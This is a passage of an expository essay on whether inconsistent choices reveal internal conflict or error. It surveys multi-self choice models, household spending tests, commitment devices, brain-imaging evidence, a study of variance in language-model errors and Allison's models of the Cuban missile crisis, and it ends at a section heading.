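Together, the two rankings explain the guest's choice from every possible plate. But neither looks like a love of cake or a wish to be polite, and it would be hard to guess what a part of him with either ranking wanted. He may simply want as much cake as he can take without looking greedy.

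Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining why someone always chooses the second-best of N options takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up. A guest who always takes the second-best slice of cake would need three rankings for eight slices and ten for a thousand, though the guest's motive stays the same. The economist Daniel McFadden mentions people who order the second-cheapest wine on the list. They may believe that the cheapest is undrinkable, and they would still need only that one belief if the list were longer.

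Compromise raises the number of rankings needed even more. If a voter always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale, it takes more than 40 rankings to explain the voter's choices among 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues think that two opposed motives, balanced in every choice, may be a better explanation. Their method can't represent this balance, because it uses only one ranking to explain the choice from each menu.

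Counting the rankings needed to fit someone's choices can also give too few selves. Suppose a shopper buys the most ethical coffee on the shelf if it meets her minimum ethical standard, and otherwise buys the cheapest. One ranking fits all her choices, with the coffees that meet her standard first, in order of ethics, and the rest below them, in order of price. But we would naturally describe her as guided sometimes by conscience and sometimes by a concern for money.

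Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude and intend it mainly for cases where an observer knows nothing about the options or the agent's reasons. They note that two rankings explain the diner convincingly partly because it is easy to say when each applies.

### Parts that decide together

*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that a multi-self theory typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves. This is true even if the rule for combining the selves is fully specified before any choices are observed.

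Suppose the rule multiplies each part's scores by the gap between its best and worst options on the menu, then adds them up. A part with more at stake therefore counts for more. The diner could have these two parts:

| | Chicken | Steak | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second part | 5 | 6 | 0 |

When only chicken and steak are available, the first part's gap is 2 and the second's is 1. Chicken scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 9 and steak scores 6, so he orders chicken. Adding frog's legs to the menu widens the second part's gap to 6. Chicken then scores 2 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 34 and steak scores 36, so he orders steak.

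Harsanyi's weighted sum cannot produce this behaviour, because it ranks steak and chicken the same way whatever else is on the menu. Adding selves can explain the diner's choices only if the menu affects how the selves combine.

Ambrus and Rozen measure how irrational an agent is by counting its violations of independence. Roughly, a menu counts as a violation if it includes the option the agent chose from some larger menu, but the agent now chooses something else. The diner has one violation, the menu of steak and chicken. In the working paper behind the article, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), they prove that an observer generally needs at most five selves for each violation. This assumes that multiplying all the selves' scores by the same positive number never changes a choice.

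Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) explain how the proof works in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*. For a rule of this kind, a group of at most five parts can settle the choice from one menu and from any smaller menu inside it that still contains the chosen option. On all other menus, the group's scores cancel out. An observer can start with one part that accounts for the consistent choices and add one such group for each violation, so k violations require at most 5k + 1 parts.

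This method gives the diner up to six parts, although two were enough. An agent choosing among four dishes can have at most ten violations, so 51 parts would explain any of the 20,736 possible patterns of choice. Kalai and colleagues need only three rankings to do this because they let the observer decide which ranking was in control of each choice.

Such flexibility can help someone who only wants to predict choices. Rosenfeld and colleagues built a program of this kind to predict which flights, hotels and news stories people would click on. They still restricted it with assumptions from psychology, such as that losses matter more to people than gains, to stop it from fitting chance patterns in the data.

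An agent's choices can refute some aggregation rules, however many parts the agent has. In Alcantud and colleagues' model, a part approves an option if it likes nothing else on the menu better, and the agent accepts every option that more than a fixed share of the parts approve. Taking a dish off the menu can't make any part stop approving of another dish, so the model can't explain why the diner accepts steak when there are three dishes but turns it down when one of the other two is removed.

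### Several goals or one goal and bad planning?

An observer can also explain any behaviour with one goal, by blaming the agent's planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an AI system could learn people's goals by watching them. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

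Suppose a woman turns off her alarm every morning and goes back to sleep. Here are three explanations:

- She wants to sleep, and she always does what she most wants.
- She wants to get up, and she always does the opposite of what she most wants.
- She wants nothing, and turning off the alarm is a reflex.

We can extend each explanation to everything else she does. Watching her for longer won't help us choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

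Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the sillier ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. By that measure, the second explanation is almost as simple as the first, since it only reverses the goal and the planner, and all three are close to the simplest possible.

A realistic account would be much longer. It might have to specify, for instance, how much the price a person will pay for a box of chocolates changes after she thinks of an irrelevant number, and why the price she'll pay for wine changes less. So a search for the simplest explanation would probably miss the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture. Program length also depends partly on the programming language.

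Together, the results of Kalai and colleagues and of Armstrong and Mindermann imply that an observer can explain the same behaviour by adding either goals or mistakes. She can assume that the agent plans perfectly and add goals until everything fits, or assume that it has one goal and add faults. She can't determine from behaviour alone how many goals or faults to add.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that she needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Researchers have tried several. Owain Evans and colleagues assumed that people have particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and estimated the biases and the preferences together. In another attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, a program started with a model of planning in which people usually choose better actions over worse ones, then adjusted the model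 to fit what people did. Researchers can also learn how people plan by observing them on tasks where their goals are already known.

People seem to make such assumptions all the time. The woman's friends would reject the second explanation at once, and they would probably agree about why. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation alone. But those assumptions may not settle whether the woman has two goals or one. We will tend to find inner conflict if we assume that people act sensibly at each moment, and mistakes if we assume that they have one stable goal.

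### Explanations that choices can refute

A claim of inner conflict limits what behaviour we should expect only if it specifies the number of parts, their goals or when each is in control. Specifying the number alone can rule out some behaviour. For example, two rankings can't explain a guest who always takes the second-largest of five slices, because that requires three. If the diner's steak-loving part is in control whenever frog's legs are on the menu, he'll never order chicken from a menu that has both steak and frog's legs, whatever else it offers.

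In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) model an agent who applies the same two criteria in the same order to every menu. The first rules out some options, and the second determines the choice from what is left. The first criterion may leave some pairs of options uncompared.

Their example is a commuter with three routes to work. Route B has less traffic than route C, but she can't compare traffic within the other pairs. C is the shortest, then A, then B. She first rules out any route that clearly has more traffic than another available route, then takes the shortest one left.

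| Open routes | Ruled out by traffic | Route she takes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | A |
| B and C | C | B |
| A and C | None | C |
| A, B and C | C | A |

She takes A over B, B over C and C over A. These two criteria can therefore produce a cycle of choices, which is impossible with the veto committee.

Suppose another commuter takes B whenever exactly one other route is open, but takes A when all three are. The model can't explain his choices. Since he takes B over A and over C, the first criterion can't rule out B in favour of either. For the same reason, any rival that survives the first criterion must lose to B on the second. So under the model he would take B when all three are open. The argument still works if he has a hundred criteria, as long as he always applies them in the same order.

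The model allows 12 of the 24 possible patterns of choice among three options. The diner's pattern may not be one of them. If he would also choose chicken over frog's legs, then he chooses chicken over either of the other dishes in a pair but not when all three are on the menu, as with route B.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that, for any number of options, an agent's choices fit the model if and only if they pass two tests.

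1. If the agent chooses an option from each of two menus, it also chooses that option when the menus are combined.
2. If the agent chooses steak over fish when nothing else is available, and also chooses steak when the menu adds a long list of pizzas, it doesn't choose fish when the menu adds only some of those pizzas.

Borah and Garg's model also has two parts but makes different predictions. Their dieter orders a small cola only when a large one is also on the menu. She would presumably refuse the large cola if it were the only one, so her choices follow the same pattern as the second commuter's and refute Manzini and Mariotti's model. But if her should-self always rules out only the option it ranks worst, her choices between two options will follow its ranking and never form a cycle. The first commuter would refute that version of the dieter's model. In *Self Control and Behavioral Choices*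 (2021), Borah and Garg work out how far a person's choices reveal what each self wants.

A theory predicts more if it also specifies what the parts want. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment in which Thomas Waite offered grey jays raisins inside tubes. All the birds preferred one raisin 28 centimetres along a tube to two raisins at 42 centimetres, and two at 42 to three at 56, but none preferred the single raisin to the three. Suppose a jay's hunger first rules out any tube that has at least two fewer raisins than another, and its fear then picks the shortest tube left. Offered all three tubes, the jay should take the two raisins. A jay that took one raisin or three would refute this account, although some other pair of criteria would still fit those choices.

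One weakness of the model is that a pattern can pass both tests without revealing the criteria behind it. An earlier version of the article, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2005), gives two different sets of facts about traffic and length that lead to the same choices of route. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) used a computer to list every pair of criteria that fits a cycle like the first commuter's, and found twelve.

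They also found explanations with only one ranking. The commuter might always prefer A to B and B to C, but fail to think of A when B is closed. She would then take C when only A and C were open, and her other choices would be the same as before. In that case the cycle comes from a lapse of attention rather than from having two criteria.

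## How can an observer tell internal conflict from error?

An observer often can't tell from choices alone whether an agent is divided. Other evidence may help, such as who lives in a household, how much people will pay to restrict their own choices, or what happens in their brains while they choose.

An observer can compare three kinds of agent. A conflicted agent has parts with different goals. A mistaken agent has one set of goals but makes the same mistake each time. A noisy agent also has one set of goals but makes random mistakes.

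### Telling couples from single people

Households are the easiest case for testing a method of detecting internal conflict, because a couple clearly has two parts. If the method can't distinguish couples from people who live alone, it is unlikely to detect conflict within a single mind.

In 1998 the economists Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori worked out how to recognise a couple from its purchases. A single consumer with stable tastes responds to prices symmetrically. Suppose the price of a packet of tea rises by a penny, and she gets just enough extra money to make up for it. The number of packets of coffee she buys will change by the same amount as her tea purchases would have if coffee had gone up by a penny instead.

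A couple can break this symmetry, because a price change may also shift the balance of power between the partners. But such shifts change spending in a consistent pattern. If the couple spends £6 more on clothes for every £3 it cuts from alcohol when the wife gains influence, that ratio should be the same whether she gains it from a price change or from a new divorce law. A couple that misreads price tags or fills its basket carelessly would also break the symmetry, but there would be no reason to expect its departures from symmetry to keep to one ratio.

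The test needs at least five goods, because any purchases would fit the pattern with fewer. Browning and Chiappori tried it on Canadian spending data. Single people's purchases were consistent with the symmetry. Couples' purchases weren't, but they departed from it in a way that fit the pattern.

### Four quarters of Spanish shopping

Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Consume Now or Later?*, looked for similar signs in choices over time. In an invented example of such choices, one partner spends £50 on restaurant meals in the first quarter, £25 in the second and £12.50 in the third, while the other spends £50 every quarter. If both have logarithmic utility from meals, their spending fits constant discount factors of 0.5 and 1. After adjusting for interest, a meal costs £10, then £8, then £6.60, so together they buy 10 meals, then about 9.4, then about 9.5.

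The couple ate out less after a price cut of 20 percent, but more after a cut of 17.5 percent. This would puzzle an observer who took them for one person, because a single person with stable tastes would need a discount factor of 0.8 or less to make the first choice and 0.825 or more to make the second.

Adams and colleagues used a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997, in which adults kept a spending diary for one week in every quarter. They followed 2,083 married couples for four quarters each, recording eight kinds of goods such as food, clothing and petrol. For each couple, they checked whether any set of stable tastes and a single discount factor could explain all the purchases. They found such a combination for 14 percent of couples.

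Interpreting that figure requires knowing how hard the test is to pass, so Adams and colleagues also generated 1,000 sets of random purchases for each couple, with the same prices and total budget. About 15 percent of these passed, so the real couples did no better than chance. The 189 people in the survey who lived alone did better than chance by about 14 percentage points.

The researchers then let the partners have different discount factors. In their working paper, this explained the behaviour of 97.2 percent of the couples. They also tried keeping one discount factor but letting the partners renegotiate how much weight each had.

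| Assumption about the couple | Real couples that fit | Random purchases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Same discount factor, fixed weights | 14% | 15% |
| Same discount factor, weights may change once | 63% | 67% |
| Same discount factor, weights may change every quarter | 98% | 99% |
| Different discount factors, fixed weights | 97% | 41% |

A model in which partners have different discount factors explains a share of couples 57 percentage points higher than the share of random purchases it explains. About three-quarters of the couples that fit this model needed discount factors no more than 0.02 apart. A model in which couples renegotiate every quarter explains slightly more couples, but it also explains nearly all random purchases, so its fit is little evidence that couples renegotiate.

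Measurement error doesn't seem to explain why the couples' choices don't fit a single discount factor. Adams and colleagues allowed for errors in the recorded prices or quantities, but even when the errors were large enough for every couple to fit the single-factor model, it beat chance by less than 5 points.

The 57 points are probably too high, though. A real couple could pass with discount factors up to 0.1 apart, but the researchers tested each couple's random purchases only with gaps no larger than the couple itself had needed. If a couple needed a gap of 0.01, for example, its random purchases were tested with gaps of 0.01 or less. Random purchases would have passed more often if they had been allowed the same range. The survey recorded what each couple bought but not which partner consumed it, so the researchers could also divide the purchases in whatever way made the model fit. They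 acknowledge that this raised the pass rate.

Adams and colleagues describe the couples as time-inconsistent, but the couples in their successful model make one plan and keep to it. In Millner and Heal's terms, the couples' preferences are time-consistent but not stationary. The result doesn't show that couples keep their bargains for long, because a year is a short time and Adams and colleagues tried renegotiation only for partners with equal discount factors.

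### Other explanations of the same shopping

Two other teams have explained purchases in the same survey without mentioning disagreement between partners. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) treated each couple as one person whose successive selves disagree, using Laibson's discount curve. This fitted 44 percent of their 3,134 households, while a constant discount factor fitted only 2 percent. The curve did about 7 percentage points better than chance, while the constant factor did barely better than chance. Households that spent heavily on tobacco were about 5 percentage points more likely to fit the curve, as we would expect if it picks up real trouble with self-control.

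Their 44 percent isn't directly comparable with the 97 percent above, because they used more kinds of goods and followed many households for longer, which makes any model harder to fit. They also proved that, without further assumptions about tastes, an observer can't use spending records to distinguish a person who knows that her later selves will overspend from one who wrongly believes that they will follow her plan. Both have an internal conflict, but the second also has a false belief.

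Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, found that a model of people who never change their plans also fits data from the same survey. In their model, part of the pleasure of a restaurant meal comes from looking forward to it, so it can make sense to put the meal off. The consumer has an "anticipating" self and an "experiencing" self, but the weights on the two change over time so that the plan stays consistent. The model fitted 49 percent of single people and 46 percent of couples, compared with 23 percent of random purchases.

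Cosaert and Potoms found the same gap as Adams and colleagues when they assumed a constant discount factor, which fitted 26 percent of single people and 11 percent of couples. But the gap nearly disappears when the model accounts for the pleasure of looking forward to things, which weakens the case that couples differ from single people.

Measuring each partner separately is a better way to tell whether their disagreement matters. In *Do Opposites Detract?* (2014), the economist Simone Schaner measured the discount factors, or patience, of husbands and wives in rural Kenya. Each couple could open joint and individual bank accounts at randomly assigned interest rates. Couples with similar patience generally put their money where it earned more. Couples whose patience differed seemed to ignore the rates, and gave up at least 52 percent more interest than the well-matched couples.

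Couples who didn't understand interest would also ignore the rates, but there is no obvious reason why their misunderstanding would depend on how similar the partners' patience is. Schaner's explanation is that partners who differ in patience save strategically, using individual accounts to keep control of the money even when a joint account pays more. The interest rates were assigned at random but the spouses weren't, so these couples might differ from the others in another way that affects how they save.

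Economists have since applied the household tests to individuals. In *A New Year, a New You?*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2017) modelled a shopper's food purchases as a compromise between a healthy self and an unhealthy one, and found that the purchases fitted the model. The apparent self-control problems were larger among younger and poorer shoppers, and were related to how shoppers described their own self-control.

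But people also eat differently when prices change or the weather turns cold. In a later version, Vermeulen, Cherchye and colleagues (2019) found that prices, budgets, advertising and weather explained about a quarter of the variation in the quality of a person's diet over time. An observer who ignored these factors would mistake some ordinary bargain-hunting for inner conflict. The other three-quarters might come from two selves, but might also include random noise.

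### Paying for fewer options

Commitment devices are harder to explain as errors. A person has a reason to restrict her later choices if she foresees a conflict with her later self, but not if she wrongly expects to keep her plans or if her choices merely vary at random.

To test demand for commitment, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, but 202 customers (28 percent) opened it. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among all 710 customers, including the 508 who turned the account down, than in a comparison group. In an earlier survey, some of the women had been more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones, and these women were more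 likely to open the account.

Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan let data-entry workers in India set themselves a daily target. Workers who missed their target earned half the normal rate for each piece of work, and those who met it earned the normal rate with no bonus. A worker with a single, consistent set of goals should choose a target of zero, because a higher one can only lower their pay for the same amount of work. But workers chose a higher one about a third of the time. They also worked harder as payday approached, and those whose effort rose most were the most likely to set targets above zero.

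Demand for commitment isn't always a sign of conflict, however. In a gym experiment with more than 1,200 people, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered some contracts that rewarded people for going more often and others that rewarded them for going less often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Inner conflict doesn't easily explain wanting both. Many people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or found it awkward to refuse.

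A single agent may also have a good reason to limit her own options. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed that people rank menus as well as the things on them, because resisting a temptation is unpleasant even when it succeeds. Give each option x a value u(x) for how good it is overall and v(x) for how tempting it is. A menu is then worth:

(the highest u + v on the menu) − (the highest v on the menu)

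Schelling's hotel guest can sleep or watch a film. Sleep has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the film has a u of 4 and a v of 3. In a room with a television, u + v is 10 for sleep and 7 for the film, so she sleeps. But that room is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 to her, because she spends the evening resisting the film, while a room without a television is worth 10. She would pay up to 3 to have the set removed, although she wouldn't have watched it. Her ranking of rooms is complete and transitive, and she does at night what she expected to do when she booked.

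The observer can therefore check when the guest pays to remove the television. If her evening self simply takes over, she should pay only when she expects to watch it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she also pays when she expects to resist watching.

Séverine Toussaert tested this in a laboratory, where a story could tempt people away from a tedious task. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred not to have access to the story, even though they expected to resist it. Nearly all of those who got access anyway, by chance, did resist. A takeover by a later self can't explain why these people wanted to avoid a temptation that they went on to resist. Fudenberg and Levine's model of two selves can, because exerting control makes the long-run self worse off. The experiment is therefore evidence against selves that take turns, but it doesn't distinguish one tempted agent from two parts that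 are present together.

### One value signal or two

Researchers have tried to find the parts directly with brain imaging. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned people as they chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. Two areas, the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one reward was available immediately. Other areas, in the outer part of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, were active whatever the delay, especially when the choice was hard. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a patient one compete to control the choice.

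But people also value immediate rewards more than delayed ones, so a brain area that measured the value of every reward on one scale would also respond most strongly to immediate ones. Glimcher, who took part in the dispute, notes that the early scanners might have missed such an area's weaker response to delayed rewards.

In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher varied the delayed reward and kept the immediate one the same. Activity in the brain areas that McClure's team had called impatient rose with the size of the delayed reward. If those areas responded only to immediate rewards, raising the delayed one from, say, $30 to $60 shouldn't have affected them. Their activity also fell with delay, along the same hyperbolic curve that described each person's own choices. In monkeys, recordings from single neurons matched the animals' choices even more closely.

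Glimcher also cites three reviews, covering hundreds of studies, in support of a single value signal. They are strong evidence against the claim that one brain area values only immediate rewards, but much weaker evidence against inner conflict in general, because a scanner might pick up the result after an agent's parts have combined their goals. Jackson and Yariv showed that averaging parts with different discount factors can produce a hyperbolic discount curve.

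In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of dieters who were choosing foods, and their results suggest how a single value signal could still have several sources. In dieters with good self-control, the signal reflected both taste and health, and an area in the outer prefrontal cortex was more active when they turned down tasty, unhealthy food. That area seemed to adjust the value signal rather than compete with it to control the choice. The scans fit both a planner restraining a doer and one person taking her health into account.

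### Systematic inconsistency without conflict

Random slips can't easily explain inconsistencies that follow a pattern, so researchers often take patterns as a sign of several selves. Glimcher argues that a single system can produce them if it codes values efficiently. A neuron can fire only so fast, and its firing is always somewhat unreliable. It would waste most of its range if it had to cover everything from a sweet to a car. So the brain seems to measure each option against the others on offer and against what it has come to expect. In the simplest version, the signal for an option is:

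signal = value ÷ (expected level + total value of all the options on offer)

Suppose the expected level is 1 and someone is choosing between snacks worth 10 and 9. The signals for the two snacks are 10/20 = 0.5 and 9/20 = 0.45, so they differ by 0.05. Adding a third snack worth 8 raises the divisor to 28, and the first two signals become 10/28 and 9/28, which differ by only about 0.036. If the neurons are as unreliable as before, the person will pick the wrong snack more often, even though the third snack is worth less than the other two. Neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex show this pattern, but the evidence from human choices is mixed.

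The expected level can cause inconsistent prices too. Glimcher describes an experiment in which hungry people said how much they would pay for 30 snacks. They then spent 300 trials bidding only on the ten snacks they had valued least. When all 30 snacks were available again, they bid about 10 percent more than before for the same foods, and the effect wore off over the next few dozen trials. There is no reason to expect a conflict between, say, greed and thrift to fade on that schedule.

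Glimcher also applies the idea to Nick Leeson, the trader who bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. As Leeson's hidden losses grew, he took bets that he would once have considered too risky, until he had lost £827 million. Glimcher's explanation is that Leeson judged each bet against a reference point above his current balance, and that people take more risks when they are below their reference point. This would account for his behaviour without a conflict between a cautious self and a reckless one. The explanation is plausible, but Leeson also had a secret to protect, and a trader who will be ruined anyway has little to lose from a bigger bet.

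The basic efficient coding formula can make someone's choices less accurate, but it can't reverse them, because dividing every value by the same total never changes their order. So it doesn't explain the diner who reliably switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu. Glimcher suggests that versions that have two stages, or that code each feature of an option separately, could produce such reversals, but researchers haven't yet established whether the brain works that way.

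### When an AI model's answers vary

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, which makes it easy to collect many attempts and see how they vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to split models' errors into two shares. The systematic share, or bias, is how far the average answer is from the right one. The variable share, or variance, is how much the answers scatter around their own average. In the version that uses squared distances:

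error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that acts inconsistently. To measure this, they define a model's "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

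The researchers tested several models from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

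Size had a less consistent effect. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were less incoherent than the smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to aim at it consistently.

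None of this shows that the models contain conflicting parts, and Hägele and colleagues didn't test what causes the variation. If the right answer is 10, and one part of a model pushes towards 7 while another pushes towards 13, the same two parts can produce any score, depending on how they combine.

| How the model answers | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts always compromise | 10 | 0 | 0 | No error |
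| The part that wants 13 always wins | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The parts take turns | 7 or 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| No parts, but a random slip of 3 either way | 7 or 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

An observer can't tell from an agent's score whether its parts are taking turns controlling its behaviour or it is making random slips. Averaging its answers doesn't distinguish the two either. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of a model's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but averaging would reduce variance from turn-taking in the same way.

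Behaviour may look irrational even when an agent has no conflicting parts, because small random differences build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, just as a walker without a compass drifts further off course the longer she walks. Livnat and Pippenger showed that a limited system with the right goal will usually make repeatable mistakes, so bias doesn't prove that the goal is wrong.

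To find parts, an observer would have to look for structure in the variation, as Birnbaum did with people who chose between gambles. An observer could ask a language model many questions in each of several conversations. If the model is cautious about everything in some conversations and bold about everything in others, its answers aren't varying independently. Even then, two parts might not be taking turns. A model builds on what it has already written, so one chance word near the start could set the tone for the rest.

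### Matching evidence to causes

The table lists the likeliest cause of each kind of evidence, along with an alternative that the observer would still have to rule out.

| Evidence | Likeliest cause | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A couple's purchases break the symmetry of a single consumer, in fixed proportions | Bargaining between partners | A chance fit, if there are few goods |
| Spending over time fits two discount factors but not one | Partners with different patience | One person who enjoys looking forward to things |
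| Someone pays to remove an option she would have taken | Conflict with a later self | One agent giving in to a strong temptation |
| Someone pays to remove an option she would have refused | The effort of resisting temptation | A long-run self paying to control a short-run self |
| Someone accepts contracts that pull in opposite directions | Noise | Reluctance to refuse an offer |
| Prices for the same goods shift after a change of range, then recover | Efficient coding | A passing change of taste |
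| Answers to one question scatter around the right one | Noise | Parts taking turns |

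## What do outsiders get wrong about governments and firms?

Governments and firms keep minutes, and their officials write memoirs, so someone who guesses today why a government did something strange may be able to check the guess in sixty years. Guesses about what goes on inside a person are harder to check, because choices, shopping records and brain scans rarely settle the question.

### Three explanations of what a government does

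The political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis to compare guesses of this kind. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles two weeks later, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

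In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) argues that most analysts think of a government as one person who acts for a reason, a view he calls Model I. In Model II, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, and most of what it does comes from their routines. In Model III, officials with different aims and unequal power bargain over what the government does, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

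Allison asks us to imagine watching a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. We would assume that each side had one player trying to win. But if one rook and one bishop kept attacking in the same way whatever the opponent did, we might suspect that separate organisations were moving them by rote. If a black rook made a move that lost Black a knight, and its only benefit was to make that rook the main guard of its side of the board, we might suspect that several players shared the pieces and that one player cared about their own importance.

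Behaviour that looks foolish from outside can come from routine as well as conflict. By 7 December 1941, the American naval commander at Pearl Harbor had received a war warning and news that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. The navy still did that day what it had done the day before. As Allison points out, anyone who assumes a single, competent actor has to suspect mass incompetence or a plot. His own explanation is that the navy was following its routines, which could be true even if everyone in it wanted only to keep the fleet safe.

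Kennedy's first defence budget produced a real conflict of goals. It gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of military spending. The Air Force cared about its share, so it protested, which baffled civilian officials. Better procedures might have saved the fleet at Pearl Harbor, but they wouldn't have resolved this conflict.

### Secret missiles in plain view

The Soviet army took great care to hide the missiles on their way to the launch sites. Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, describes the precautions in his *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962). His men unloaded the missiles only at night, with the ships and ports blacked out, and moved them between midnight and five in the morning. They wore Cuban uniforms and were forbidden to give orders in Russian. Cuban lorries set off on decoy routes an hour or more before each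 convoy, and there were fake road accidents with "injured" people to evacuate. Yet at the launch sites, missiles and rows of tents stood where spy planes could photograph them.

Model I requires one purpose that explains both the secrecy and the exposure. If Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles so that he could trade them for something, he had no need for fake accidents, and he would have done better to let them find missiles that were ready to fire. It makes more sense that he thought camouflage would take too long, but his plan depended on staying hidden for those last few weeks.

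In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Allison preferred a Model II explanation. The Soviet intelligence services were responsible for secrecy in transit and were good at it. The missile troops then took over and built the launch sites as they always had in the Soviet Union, without camouflage.

An analyst using Model III would look for officials who stood to gain from poor concealment, or from keeping quiet about it. For example, a commander might care more about finishing on time than about staying hidden. Allison couldn't develop this explanation much because he had very little evidence about disputes among Soviet officials.

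### What the archives showed

In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified documents about the operation, and the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* introduces English translations of more than thirty of them. The documents support Model II in some respects. Soviet missile troops were used to digging shelters to live in, but the rain and humidity made this impossible in Cuba. They put up tents instead, which Statsenko calls one of the main signs that gave them away. The planners had ignored the rainy season, and hadn't found out that Cuban electricity ran at a frequency their equipment couldn't use.

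But the officers in Cuba noticed that the missiles would be hard to hide, and weren't blindly repeating what they had done at home. According to Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the brink*, Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the missile forces, told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles after visiting Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert. When Statsenko flew over the proposed sites in July, he saw that the palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues immediately told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

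Statsenko's teams then inspected 151 areas on foot to find ten launch sites. He complains that the areas they considered most suitable were "not approved". Radchenko and Zubok add that Moscow rejected some locations because they didn't match its original directive. The troops also tried to cover their equipment with nets, but these were green like Russian forests and stood out against the dry Cuban ground. So part of the puzzle was the outsiders' own mistake, because the troops had tried to camouflage the sites but had done it badly.

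As far as we can tell, everyone involved wanted to keep the Soviet missiles in Cuba hidden. *Rethinking Allison's Models* helps describe what went wrong. Bendor and Hammond (1992) sort explanations of policy by whether there are one or many decision makers, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. They stress that officials who all want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. For instance, nobody in Washington wanted an American U-2 to stray into Soviet airspace at the height of the crisis, but one did, and Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word."

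Bendor and Hammond also object that the single actor in Allison's Model I knows everything that matters, even though a rational person can be uncertain or misinformed. If Khrushchev believed that palm trees would hide the missiles, it made sense for him to send them in secret. A version of Model I that allows for mistaken beliefs explains his order quite well, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected him.

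A smaller conflict of goals might explain it. HistoryNet recounts that Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, objected in May that the Americans would easily spot the launchers, but Khrushchev went ahead. A review in The American Scholar quotes another warning, that Cuba had no place "to hide a chicken". An officer who had seen such warnings fail would have reason to keep the next one to himself, even if he badly wanted the operation to succeed. This is only my best guess at a Model III explanation.

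The officers who wrote reports after the crisis had reputations to protect, so their reports also need careful reading. Biryuzov (1962), in *Report, S. Biryuzov to Marshal of the Soviet Union*, blames the troops' "careless attitude" to concealment and doesn't mention palm trees. Statsenko blames the choice of sites. A historian with only one of these reports would have a much simpler account of what went wrong.

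Biryuzov is more candid about the "extraordinary centralization of control" in the General Staff, which he says led to worse decisions about conditions in Cuba. Moscow controlled nearly everything, but the operation was badly coordinated because the people making the decisions couldn't see those conditions for themselves.

### A firm that fixes one problem at a time

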